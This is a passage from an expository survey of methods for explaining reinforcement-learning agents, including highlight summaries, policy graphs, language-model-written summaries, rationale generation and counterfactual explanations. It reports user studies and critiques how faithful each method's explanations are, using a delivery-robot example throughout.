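The five top-scoring moments may all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new moment scores higher. A less important moment can therefore stay in the summary if no similar moment scores higher.

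For example, 35 states share the delivery robot's highest score, 29. In these states, the battery is too low even to reach the customer. Five clips of them would all show the robot charging and then leaving. A viewer would reasonably conclude that it charges before every trip, although it leaves immediately in most states. The diversity step might keep a clip of a short dry trip, but the viewer still wouldn't know that such trips are common.

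### What viewers concluded

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In their first experiment, 40 people recruited online watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better player. They chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play. They also did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips overall, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the best, apparently because the best one took more risks early on.

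In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs. The diversity step helped further with the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games.

Viewers often based their choice on a single event. When they rejected the 200-game agent, for example, many mentioned a clip in which the ghosts caught it. They were right about the agent, but one death in five selected clips is weak evidence of how often it dies. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so they don't give one event too much or too little weight.

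Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. For one pair in the first experiment, people judged more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

Another weakness is that the importance scores come from the agent's own action values, which may be wrong. The delivery robot cannot observe road closures, so a dry trip would still score 1 even if a closure lengthened the way home and the robot broke down. HIGHLIGHTS would almost certainly leave that trip out.

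Someone choosing between two agents may learn most from a summary of the moments when the agents would act differently, which is the idea behind *I Don't Think So* (2021). In one comparison of explanation formats, a video explanation did best at revealing an agent's goals.

### Starting the agent somewhere unusual

Even a perfect selection rule can only choose from what the agent has done. If staff plug in the delivery robot every night, it always sets out with 20 units of battery, and no recording will show it charging.

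*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to show people how an agent behaves in unfamiliar situations. The researchers run the agent, pause it at a random moment, and let a second policy steer it somewhere it rarely goes. The original policy then takes back control, and viewers watch what happens. Steering the agent there, rather than placing it there, ensures that the situation is one it could reach.

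An online study tested the method with a simple agent that moves through four connected rooms. Participants watched ten clips, then answered ten questions about how the agent would behave when it started in a different room. One group saw random clips from the usual starting room, another saw critical moments from the same room, and a third saw clips from unusual starting points.

| Clips shown | Picked the agent's real behaviour from three videos | Predicted success or failure |
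|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical moments | 15% | 64% |
| Unusual starting points | 36% | 69% |

Each group in the first task had only ten people, and guessing would have scored 33%. The people who saw unusual starting points therefore did little better than chance, but the others did far worse. The agent usually succeeded from its normal room and failed from the new one, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded. Viewers who had seen only successes probably chose that video. Frost and colleagues noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

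On the second task, with 17 to 21 people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also tested the method under ideal conditions, since they could program the steering policy by hand. They expect it to be of little use when the environment changes. If snow made the delivery robot use 3 units of battery per block, clips from snow-free days would not show the consequences, wherever the robot started.

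### Graphs of grouped situations

A graph can show how situations lead into one another, which separate clips cannot. Each node stands for a group of similar situations, and each arrow shows an action and how often it leads to the next group. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy‑graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, developed a method called CAPS that draws such graphs in five steps:

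1. Ask users for short descriptions that may be true or false of a situation, such as "moving right quickly".
2. Record up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and group similar situations with a clustering algorithm. More groups make the graph more accurate but harder to read, so CAPS picks the number that minimizes a total of three things: the error in the estimated value of each group, the unpredictability of the agent's action within a group, and a penalty for every extra group.
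3. Mark the critical groups, where the agent most strongly favours one action.
4. Draw the arrows. If 30 of the 100 recorded steps in one group lead to another, the arrow between them gets a probability of 30%.
5. Label each group with the descriptions that hold for enough of its situations, joined by "and" or "or".

Each node also displays how many steps remain on average and how likely the agent is to fail from there.

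One example is Mountain Car, in which a car at the bottom of a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill to its goal, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. In the graph, the car first alternates between accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting. When it is high on the left slope, it coasts, and its momentum carries it down and up the other side. A reader can follow the whole manoeuvre along the arrows, whereas a decision tree would give only the action for each position and speed.

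The grouping can also make a policy that involves no chance look random. Suppose a graph of the delivery robot has a node for "customer more than 2 blocks away". If every state is equally common, the robot goes in 45% of the states in this group and charges in 55%. The percentages on the arrows come from differences in battery and weather that the grouping hides, not from chance. A graph with the groups "enough battery for the round trip" and "not enough" would show 100% on both arrows.

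Labels can also be too vague. For a pole balanced on a cart, CAPS produced a label that describes the cart as "either moving left or right" and on the left or in the middle, which rules out very little.

Liu and colleagues tested the graphs with 163 online workers, who saw one frame of Mountain Car and had to find the matching node and then name the car's likely next action. With CAPS, 70% got both right, against 16% with the best of the earlier graphs (the paper's abstract gives 80% and 10%). Without a graph, only 3% named the right action, since most people don't expect a car to back away from its goal. The earlier graphs had no verbal labels, so much of the improvement may come from the labels rather than the grouping. Workers also learned the correct node before answering the question about the action. The study therefore shows that people can look up an action in a labelled graph, which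 is easier than explaining why the car rocks back and forth.

In a second study, students could ask the system up to three "what if" questions about an agent. Afterwards, 48% felt more confident that they understood the Mountain Car agent and 18% felt less confident. For a simpler task, 29% felt more confident and 20% felt less confident.

### Calculating an intention

A policy graph can also support statements about purpose. Montese calculates an agent's intention, the probability that it will later perform a certain action in a certain kind of situation, from an intention-aware policy graph. An analyst first lists possible desires of this form, such as stopping at a stop sign. The probability on each arrow has two parts:

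P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, which are how often the agent chooses action a in situation s and how often that action leads to situation s′. The agent's intention is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end with the desired action in the desired kind of situation.

For example, suppose a half-trained delivery robot has 10 units of battery and faces a wet trip of 4 blocks. It goes immediately 20% of the time and tries to charge first the other 80%. The charger works on 90% of attempts and otherwise puts the robot out of service. Once charged, the robot always goes.

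- **Reaching the customer:** the robot can go immediately (0.2) or charge successfully and then go (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), so the intention is 0.92.
- **Setting off with enough battery to get home:** only the second path counts, so the intention is 0.72.

If the robot charges successfully, the second figure rises from 0.72 to 1. That supports the explanation "it charged so that it could get home".

The 0.72 reflects both the robot's choices and the charger's reliability. Montese separates them using the "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. Here it is 0.9, because even a robot that always chose to charge would depend on the charger working. The gap between 0.72 and 0.9 is due to the robot's choices, and the gap between 0.9 and 1 is due to the charger.

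Montese has applied these graphs to recordings of real driving, where they can also reveal misconduct such as ignoring a stop sign. But the calculation covers only desires that someone has listed, so if an analyst doesn't think to include "save time", it can't appear as the reason a car ran a stop sign.

### Charts for teams of agents

Teams are harder to summarize because the number of joint situations grows rapidly with every added agent. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) build a graph of the team's behaviour, find the single most probable path from start to goal, and reduce it to a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each completed task. In their search-and-rescue example, a drone and a ground robot rescue a victim, two ground robots clear an obstacle, and then the drone puts out a fire.

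The researchers compared the chart with an animation of the same path. The 116 participants, mostly students and other young adults, answered two questions with each format, such as which robots are needed to remove an obstacle. They got an average of 1.8 right with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. But they rated the two formats about the same on understanding, satisfaction and trust, and rated the chart significantly higher only on completeness. If the researchers had only asked for opinions, they would have missed most of the chart's advantage.

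The chart is useful for showing who does what and in which order, but it shows only the most likely run, which may still be rare. If a path has ten steps and each has a probability of 80%, the team follows the whole path in only about 11% of runs, so a supervisor who expects the charted order will usually be wrong.

Boggess and colleagues also generated written answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" When they removed irrelevant robots and facts from the answers and stated which robots had to cooperate, scores rose from 2.3 to 5.2 out of 6. These methods assume a team trained to act as one. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the same researchers extended the methods to teams whose members decide separately and again found that summaries helped people answer questions.

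### Text written by a language model

Viewers of clips have to find the pattern for themselves. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, give that job to a language model. Their method, SySLLM, has three stages:

1. **Describe:** run the agent many times and turn each observation and action into a plain sentence, using a program written for that task.
2. **Summarize:** give the language model these descriptions along with an account of the task, and ask for a short summary of the policy. If the record is too long, the model summarizes parts of it and then combines the results.
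3. **Select:** generate several summaries and measure how close each is in meaning to the average of them all. The method keeps one at a middle distance, because the closest tend to be too general and the farthest too specific.

The summary for one agent, which could see only the squares next to it, described a "right-wall method" of moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning.

To check the model's summaries, the researchers had graduate students who study reinforcement learning watch two-minute videos of eight agents and write their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into separate points and counted a partial match as half. On average, the model's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted 84% of the model's points. Every student rejected the model's claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent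 tiles".

Admoni and colleagues regard this as a low rate of invention, though roughly one point in six still failed. The experts also saw only two minutes of video, while the model had a record of 50 runs in most tasks. Their agreement shows that the text fits the video, but a habit that looks consistent for two minutes may not last for 50 runs.

A fluent summary can easily describe a strategy where there is none. One agent in the survival game Crafter chose every action at random, yet the model's summary described its behaviour as "predictable" and criticized its "lack of strategic adaptation". The agent's poor results could be expected, but nobody could have predicted its next action. The experts still gave this summary the highest precision of all, 93%.

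In a separate study, 192 people compared SySLLM's text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. The text was the better guide to the agent's behaviour according to 75.5% of participants. They then had to match a summary to one of three short videos. They did better than chance with both formats, with no significant difference between the two. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

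Some participants thought the text did more than describe behaviour. In *SySLLM* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, one participant reported identifying "many strategies and code that the agent is using". Another liked that the summary explained why the agent turned at odd moments. But the language model had no access to the agent's network, so any reason it gave was a guess based on the record.

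### Detecting a false generalization

In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) acknowledges that summaries become harder to check for faithfulness as they become more abstract and fluent. The problem also affects reports that language models write about other language-model agents.

A reader can start by asking what count would show that a sentence in the summary is wrong. Admoni and colleagues support the claim that an agent "turns toward nearest key/door" with its 93% success rate and short runs, but an agent with a different habit could get the same results. A direct test would count how often the agent turned towards the nearest key or door when one was in view. "Lack of strategic adaptation" is much harder to test, since it is unclear what to count.

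*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a more systematic check. The method lists the conditions under which an agent takes each action, measures how well those conditions represent the recorded data, and turns them into rules that researchers can run in the agent's place. If the rules perform badly, the explanation leaves out something important.

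Checking a summary against the original record can miss mistakes, because the record may be unrepresentative. Suppose that every wet trip in the delivery robot's log was to a customer 5 blocks away. The round trip needs a full battery of 20 units, so the robot charged first whenever it had less. A language model might write "The robot charges before trips in the rain", and a check of the log would find almost no exceptions. To expose the mistake, someone has to test the robot in a situation that the log doesn't contain. For example, on a wet trip of 1 block with 10 units of battery, the robot leaves without charging.

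## Ordinary-language reasons for actions

A summary covers what an agent usually does, but a customer whose parcel is late wants to know why the robot did one particular thing. The most familiar answer is a sentence with "because" in it. Such a sentence is easy to understand, but whether it is true depends largely on how it was produced. A program can build it from the conditions in the agent's policy, a neural network can learn to write it from people's explanations of their own actions, or a language model can write it from whatever evidence it is given.

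### Sentences filled in from the policy

A template is a sentence with blanks that a program fills with conditions from the policy, such as "The robot charged because …". Hayes and Shah (2017) designed a well-known template method for people who work alongside robots in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. They note that even a worker who can read a robot's control code may not find the part that matters for the job at hand.

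Hayes and Shah's method describes each situation by facts that are either true or false, such as "it is raining", and reports which facts hold when the agent takes an action. To explain why the agent took one action and not another, it compares similar situations in which the agent takes each. They applied the method to hand-written rules and to agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they present it as a way for non-experts to find faults.

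A template prevents invented reasons, because its wording is fixed and someone can check every blank against the policy. The drawback is that its answers can be long. A full answer to "When does the delivery robot charge?" has ten parts, one for each combination of distance and weather, unless the list of facts includes whether the battery covers the round trip.

In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) compared this kind of text with their own system, PolicyExplainer, which draws the conditions behind an action as a diagram. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both to question a simulated taxi. All ten preferred the diagrams, and several gave up on some of the text explanations. When they finished a text explanation of why the taxi had taken an action, they took an average of 98 seconds to feel they understood it, compared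 with 40 seconds for the diagrams.

This result doesn't show that pictures are better than words. The text listed every condition for an action, whereas PolicyExplainer showed one rule for a "why" question and the three most common rules for a "when" question. The students may have preferred the shorter answer, which would fit Miller's finding that people want only one or two causes. They also decided for themselves when they had understood, and nobody tested whether they were right.

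### Reasons learned from people thinking aloud

People often can't say exactly why they did something, so they come up with a plausible reason when asked, and others usually accept it. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an AI system could do the same and explain an agent's action as if a human had performed it. The researchers acknowledge that such an explanation, or rationale, need not reflect how the agent really decided.

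The researchers tried this on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of moves and comments. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules that generates a similar comment for any move, and used it to train an encoder-decoder network, a design from machine translation. The encoder converts symbols for the game board and the move into numbers, and the decoder converts the numbers into a sentence, one word at a time.

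On three maps, the network's sentences matched the correct grammar rule in 78%, 69% and 80% of cases, compared with at most 20% for always using the most common type of comment. But a match means only that the sentence fits the grammar's model of what a human player would say. The network's input also included the situation after the move, so a rationale could draw on events the agent had not yet seen when it chose.

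Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with a much larger collection of real comments. They gathered it as follows:

1. The player makes a move, and the game pauses for ten seconds while a microphone records the player's reason.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text, which the player can correct. If the player repeats a move for the same reason, one click reuses the comment.
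3. After the game, the player goes through all the moves and comments again and makes any final changes.

Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 comments this way, and the researchers trained the network on them without further editing. Some speech recognition errors remained. One of the network's rationales describes a concern about what happens if "the law goes to the right of the screen", where a player had presumably said "log".

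The researchers trained two versions. The focused-view network received only a 7 × 7 window around the frog and tended to produce short reasons about immediate dangers, such as "The path in front of me was clear". The complete-view network received the whole board and produced longer reasons that sounded more like planning. When the frog moved right, for example, the network's reason was that being nearer the centre would leave more time to react to cars from either side.

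In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales. One came from one of two networks, one was a random comment from the collection, and one was the human comment that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. Participants rated whether each rationale made them confident in the frog's ability, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. Both networks scored higher than the random comments on all four questions but lower than the best human comments. Random comments are easy to beat, so this mainly shows that the networks' rationales were sensible.

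In the second study, 65 other people compared the two networks directly. The complete-view rationales gave more of them confidence in the agent (48 to 15). Participants also preferred these rationales when a robot had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

### Pleasing people without reporting the agent's reason

In the first of these studies, human players had made all the moves that participants rated. The rationales could not have reported an agent's reasons because there was no agent, yet participants readily judged how well the rationales helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did".

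This is possible because the network receives a description of the game and a move, and produces what a player would probably say about them. It never receives the agent's policy or action values, so two agents that make the same move for different reasons get the same rationale. Suppose one delivery robot charges before the wet trip of 4 blocks because 10 units of battery won't get it home, while another has a fault that makes it charge whenever it rains. "It's wet out, so I'd better top up first" fits both robots, so a depot manager couldn't tell from it that the second one needs repair.

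Human reasons may also be a poor guide to an agent's. We can often guess why another person did something because we make decisions in similar ways, but Ehsan and colleagues themselves note that reinforcement learning agents don't learn to play Frogger as humans do.

There is still a good case for rationales because they are fast enough to accompany an agent as it acts, need no technical knowledge, and may help people work comfortably with a machine. In the 2017 experiment, 53 people imagined being trapped under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food. They watched three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationales, one announced each action ("I will move right"), and one displayed only numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationales, and one said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". They only watched videos, though, so the experiment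 can't show whether rationales improve actual teamwork.

The main objection to rationales is that they can create false confidence. In the 2019 comparison, both sets of rationales described the same moves, but many more people trusted the agent's ability when the wording suggested planning. One participant praised the complete-view rationales for taking "the entire picture" into account. The researchers had found, however, that an agent could learn to play well with only a limited view of the board. Complete-view rationales for such an agent could imply that it was watching a truck it could not observe.

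Ehsan and colleagues accept the loss of accuracy in return for speed and suggest adding other explanations when people need more technical detail. That may be reasonable for a harmless surprise, such as a household robot taking the long way round a table. But the rationale doesn't help someone decide whether the robot is safe, because it would sound just as sensible if the robot were faulty.

### Giving a language model evidence first

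A language model can write rationales without any collection of players' comments. But if it has little evidence about an agent, it tends to describe what a sensible agent would be doing. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by supplying the conditions behind each action:

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's choices, using the DAgger method that VIPER builds on.
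2. When someone asks about an action, follow the tree for that situation and keep the conditions along the path.
3. Turn the conditions into plain statements, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", and put them in a prompt. The prompt also describes the task, says what the conditions mean, gives examples by a human expert and warns that the agent may not always act sensibly.
4. Have the language model write a short explanation from this material.

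The researchers tested the method mainly on a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. They can follow a "rescue" strategy, dealing with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, or a "search" strategy, exploring every room first. Sometimes a move fits both strategies. For example, an engineer who goes east could be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. The path can show which strategy the engineer is following, since under the search strategy it consists mostly of checks on which rooms the team has explored.

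In 20 ambiguous cases of this kind, all from agents that were searching, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 when it had the path. It identified none when it had examples of the agent's earlier choices instead, or only the current situation. Without the path, it nearly always described the agent as a rescuer. When agents ignored rubble and victims and walked a fixed route, GPT-4 recognized the pattern in 80% of cases with the path, 5% with the examples, and none with the situation alone.

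The language model also shortens the evidence. In one worked example from the prompt, the path contains 32 conditions, most of them about where the engineer and medic are not. The explanation for it mentions one pile of rubble that the engineer may be trying to reach. This is much easier to read than a template with 32 clauses, but it includes a guess about the engineer's purpose, which the conditions only suggest. For agents that were searching and still some way from their destination, the explanations named the correct strategy in 90% of cases but the exact destination in only 25%.

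A path covers one decision, so it may reveal little about the next. When rescuing agents were about to complete a goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted their following action in 40% of cases from its path-based explanations, compared with 75% when it had worked from examples of earlier choices. *Understanding Your Agent*, an earlier paper by the same group (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), let users ask follow-up questions, including what the agent would do if something were different. The path describes only the situation that occurred, so answers about changed situations should be checked by running the agent in them.

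The method also depends on how well the tree copies the agent. The trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in search and rescue, but only 78% of the time in Pac-Man and 75% in finding a red ball. Zhang and colleagues produce an explanation only when the tree and the agent agree, to avoid explaining an action the agent didn't take. This leaves about a fifth of the Pac-Man agent's decisions unexplained, and these may well include the unusual ones that people most want to ask about. Even when the two agree, the tree's reason for the action may differ from the agent's, as happened with the power-grid tree.

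### What readers learned and what they missed

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched a search-and-rescue agent and predicted its next action, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was either the path-based text, a template listing the conditions on the path, text a language model wrote from examples of the agent's earlier choices, or text by a human expert.

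| Path-based text compared with | Predicting the next action | Which text people found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Better | Not asked |
| Template | Better | Path-based text |
| Text from earlier choices | Better | No clear difference |
| Human expert's text | No clear difference | Human expert's text |

The path-based text and the template came from the same conditions, so the advantage of the path-based text must come from selection, wording and the inferred purpose. Readers did not prefer it to the text from earlier choices, even though the path-based text led to better predictions. In interviews, some said they noticed that the text from earlier choices didn't match what the agent was doing but still rated it at least as highly, reasoning that it could have been true of an agent with another strategy.

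The instructions warned participants that explanations could be wrong and asked them to mark any errors. The most worrying result is that there was no significant relationship between the explanations they marked and those that contained invented facts. With only 29 people, the study could have missed a weak ability to spot errors, but it provides no evidence that users will catch them.

Invented facts did make readers less likely to prefer the path-based text when the alternative was the template, possibly because the template showed them the true conditions. If so, that is a reason to show the conditions along with the fluent version, even if few people want to read them all.

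Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanations may not reflect how the agent actually decides, but argue that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. We can predict a dog's behaviour well enough from a rough idea of what it wants. The argument is convincing for a shopkeeper who needs to guess when the delivery robot will leave. It fails for a customer disputing a late delivery, who could complain to the wrong person if the reason given is wrong, even if that reason usually predicts the robot's behaviour.

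### Conversation instead of fixed answers

Another approach is to have a separate program work out the answer and use the language model only to interpret the question and phrase the reply. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) with 131 lay people who had to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 possible activities, each worth points, but the family couldn't do them all. For example, cooking dinner might clash with taking the children to a match. Participants had 15 minutes to find the combination worth the most points.

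A planning program calculated which activities conflicted and which the family would have to drop. In one group, 65 people chose questions from a fixed list, such as "Why are these goals not satisfied?", and received template answers. The other 66 could ask questions in their own words. A language model matched each question to a type that the program could answer, and the interface showed people this interpretation. The model then put the program's result into ordinary language. It also suggested questions, because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of any. Participants took 62% of their questions from these suggestions.

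| | Template answers | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 14% | 15% |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The conversation group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful than the template group did, but their plans were hardly any better. They asked half as many questions, partly because a single question such as "Can I add anything else?" could trigger a separate calculation for every remaining activity. People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the conversation group, but not in the template group. The conversations may have helped, or more capable or motivated participants may have asked more questions.

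Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the mistakes, the model either asked for clarification it didn't need or replied without running a necessary new calculation. They did not measure whether the final wording was faithful to the program's results, and a model can misstate a correct calculation. The study also covered only one task, in which participants helped make the plan. People questioning a robot's finished decision may care less about convenience and more about whether the answer is right.

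### Three reasons for one wet trip

Here are three reasons the delivery robot could give for charging when it has 10 units of battery, the customer is 4 blocks away and it is raining. Bold type marks the words that someone can check by reading the robot's log or running its policy.

| Method | Reason |
|---|---|
| Template | "**The robot charged** because **it was raining**, **the customer was 4 blocks away** and **the battery was below 16 units**." |
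| Rationale | "**It was raining** and I didn't fancy getting stranded, so **I topped up** to be on the safe side." |
| Path-based | "**The robot charged** because **it was raining** and **10 units were too few to reach a customer 4 blocks away and return**. It was probably making sure that it could get home." |

An auditor can test the word "because" in the template by changing one condition at a time. The robot would have left immediately if the weather had been dry, if the customer had been 2 blocks away or if the battery had been at 16 units, so all three conditions mattered. The rationale is the most natural of the three explanations, but it names no distance or battery level, and nothing in the log could show that the robot "didn't fancy" anything. The rationale also wrongly suggests that rain alone is enough to make the robot charge.

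The path-based reason is almost as easy to read as the rationale and keeps most of the template's facts. The last sentence is a guess about purpose, as the word "probably" shows. Montese's measure of intention could test that guess.

This version assumes a tree that reproduces the policy exactly, and smaller trees can give much worse reasons. The tree with battery thresholds of 4 and 10 wrongly chooses "go" on this trip, so Zhang and colleagues' method would produce no explanation. The tree with thresholds of 8 and 20 correctly chooses "charge", but its path contains only two conditions, that the customer is more than 2 blocks away and that the battery is below 20 units. A language model could turn these into "The robot charged because it had a long way to go and its battery wasn't full." Both reasons are true and sound plausible, but they don't fully explain the choice, because on a dry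 day the robot leaves without charging for the same customer at the same battery level.

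## Changes to the situation that would change the action

Counterfactual statements are easier to check than reasons such as "it had a long way to go". They say what the agent would have done in a changed situation, so someone can put the agent in that situation and see whether it does that.

Researchers call the changed situation a counterfactual state. It differs from the actual situation by the smallest realistic change that would make the agent choose differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied the idea to agents that play video games. If s is the actual situation, π the policy and a′ the action that somebody expected, the task is to find the situation s′ that solves this problem:

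minimize d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) = a′ and s′ being realistic

An early method for classifiers, by Wachter and colleagues, looks for a changed input x′ that minimizes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). Here f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output someone wants, λ sets how much missing y′ matters, and d(x, x′) measures how far x′ is from the original input x. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that this formula has no term for realism, so the result can be a change that could never happen.

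### Three true answers for one wet trip

With 10 units of battery and a customer 4 blocks away in the rain, the delivery robot charged instead of going. It would have gone if the rain had stopped first, if the customer had been 2 blocks nearer, or if it had held 6 more units. Slightly smaller changes would not have been enough. With the customer 1 block nearer, the round trip would still have taken 12 units, and with 5 more units of battery, the robot would have been one unit short.

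Many other answers are just as valid. Each of the 120 states in which the robot goes is a situation in which it would have acted differently. Eight of them differ from the actual situation in only one fact. Which one counts as the smallest change depends on how d is defined:

| Change | Facts changed | Total change in units | Total change as a share of each fact's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain stops | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
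| Customer 2 blocks nearer | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 more units of battery | 1 | 6 | 0.32 |
| Customer 1 block nearer and 2 more units | 2 | 3 | 0.36 |

The answer is the rain if the designers add up raw units, but the battery if they divide each change by the range of possible values. The robot's policy is the same in both cases, so what they call "the" reason would depend on their choice of measure.

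The formula also doesn't account for who is asking. If listeners have a particular comparison in mind, the answer should address it. Otherwise, it helps to consider what they can do with the answer. Depot staff should hear about the battery, because they can plug the robot in earlier. A dispatcher who assigns parcels to robots can use the distance. The customer can't change any of the three facts, but she can check for herself whether it is raining.

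Gajcin and Dusparic recommend leaving out changes that people can't make, such as to their age or race. That is sensible for advice but risky when someone wants to contest a decision. If a robot serves one street later than another, a resident of the later street needs to know that her address caused the delay, even though she can't move house.

### Whether the agent could get there

A changed situation can look almost identical to the real one and still be impossible to reach from it. In a chess example from Gajcin and Dusparic, a method designed for classifiers found a position where a certain move would be best. The position was very similar to the actual one, but no sequence of legal moves could lead from the actual position to it.

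Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search through sequences of actions that start from the actual situation. They give each sequence a penalty, L = αR + βF + γS, where α, β and γ are weights and the three parts are:

- **R:** the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- **F:** 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions.
- **S:** 1 minus the probability that the agent would then choose a′. Repeated simulations estimate this, since chance events may interfere along the way.

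The search keeps the lowest-penalty sequence that ends with the agent choosing a′. F is meant to prevent misleading answers. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and prefers the blue key to the red one. The explanation "It would have gone to the door had it picked up the red key" may be true, but it gives a false impression of the agent, which goes for the blue key.

For the delivery robot's wet trip, the only answer this search can find is to charge and then go with 20 units. That forecast helps a customer but doesn't explain why the robot charged. The three counterfactuals above describe other ways the run could have started. The robot can't reach any of them from that moment, because the weather and the customer stay the same during a run and the charger always fills the battery to 20 units, not 16.

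A different starting state may require a different earlier action. Suppose the robot's previous job was a dry trip of 2 blocks, which it began with 14 units and finished with 10. Had it charged before that job, it would have returned with 16 units and left immediately on the wet trip. This is true, but it makes the robot seem at fault for skipping a charge that its policy would never make, since 14 units were plenty for a trip that needed 4. One way to limit changes to the past is to let at most k of the agent's actions differ, an approach that *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on.

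Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tested two kinds of search on a simulated agent that moves bicycles between five stations. For 100 decisions where the best and worst actions differed greatly in value, finding an explanation took about 35 seconds when the search looked for future changes and 71 seconds when it rewrote the agent's past. Every situation the searches found obeyed basic rules, such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold. After many hours of training, a neural network that generated situations directly took less than a millisecond, but 18% of its situations broke a rule.

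These searches need a simulator or some other way to try out actions, which may not exist for a robot on a real street. The test was also lenient because it counted any change of action, even a change from moving six bicycles to moving seven, which few people would ask about.

### Redrawing what the agent sees

Many agents receive pictures instead of a list of facts. The smallest change to a picture is often useless as an explanation, because invisible adjustments to its pixels can be enough to switch the action. Olson and colleagues avoid this by searching among the agent's internal descriptions of pictures:

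1. Take the numbers that the agent's network computes just before it chooses an action, and compress them with a second network trained so that points near a real example also tend to be realistic.
2. Move this compressed point as little as possible while raising the probability that the agent chooses a′.
3. Have another network draw the new picture. It combines the action probabilities at the new point with a description of the original picture that leaves out clues about the action.

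Some of the drawings show impossible situations. One drawing for the submarine game Seaquest has two submarines, although the player only ever has one. Still, when 30 people rated images from the game Space Invaders from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), the drawings averaged 4.0 and real images averaged 5.0.

Olson and colleagues then asked 60 people without machine-learning expertise to find a faulty Space Invaders agent, which could not see its own ship. After watching videos of it and a normal agent, 17 of the 30 people in one group picked the faulty one. After studying the drawings, 27 did, and 60% could name the fault, which none of them had managed before. The other group saw real images instead, each the closest match among 25 million recorded frames in which the agent acted differently. Correct answers in that group fell from 19 to 14, a drop that was not statistically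 significant. The closest real frame often differed greatly from the original, with many aliens added or removed, so nobody could tell which difference mattered.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested whether such drawings change what the agent does. When they showed the two Space Invaders agents drawings made by the earlier method, only 17% to 18% of the drawings produced the intended action. The test may be a little harsh, because each agent saw four copies of one drawing instead of the usual four successive frames, which let it detect movement. But the result suggests that people found a real fault using drawings that were mostly wrong about the action. They could do so because the ship never moved in any of the faulty agent's drawings, a good clue that the agent ignored it.

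Huber and colleagues' own method sorts recorded images by the action the agent chose, then trains a network to convert images from one group to another, as similar networks turn photographs of horses into zebras. The network learns to produce images that look real, seem to belong to the new group, and can be converted back into the original. Between 46% and 70% of these images produced the intended action. The rest failed at least partly because the training relies on a second network's prediction of what the agent would do, rather than on the agent itself. Designers could run each image through the agent and discard the failures before anyone sees them.

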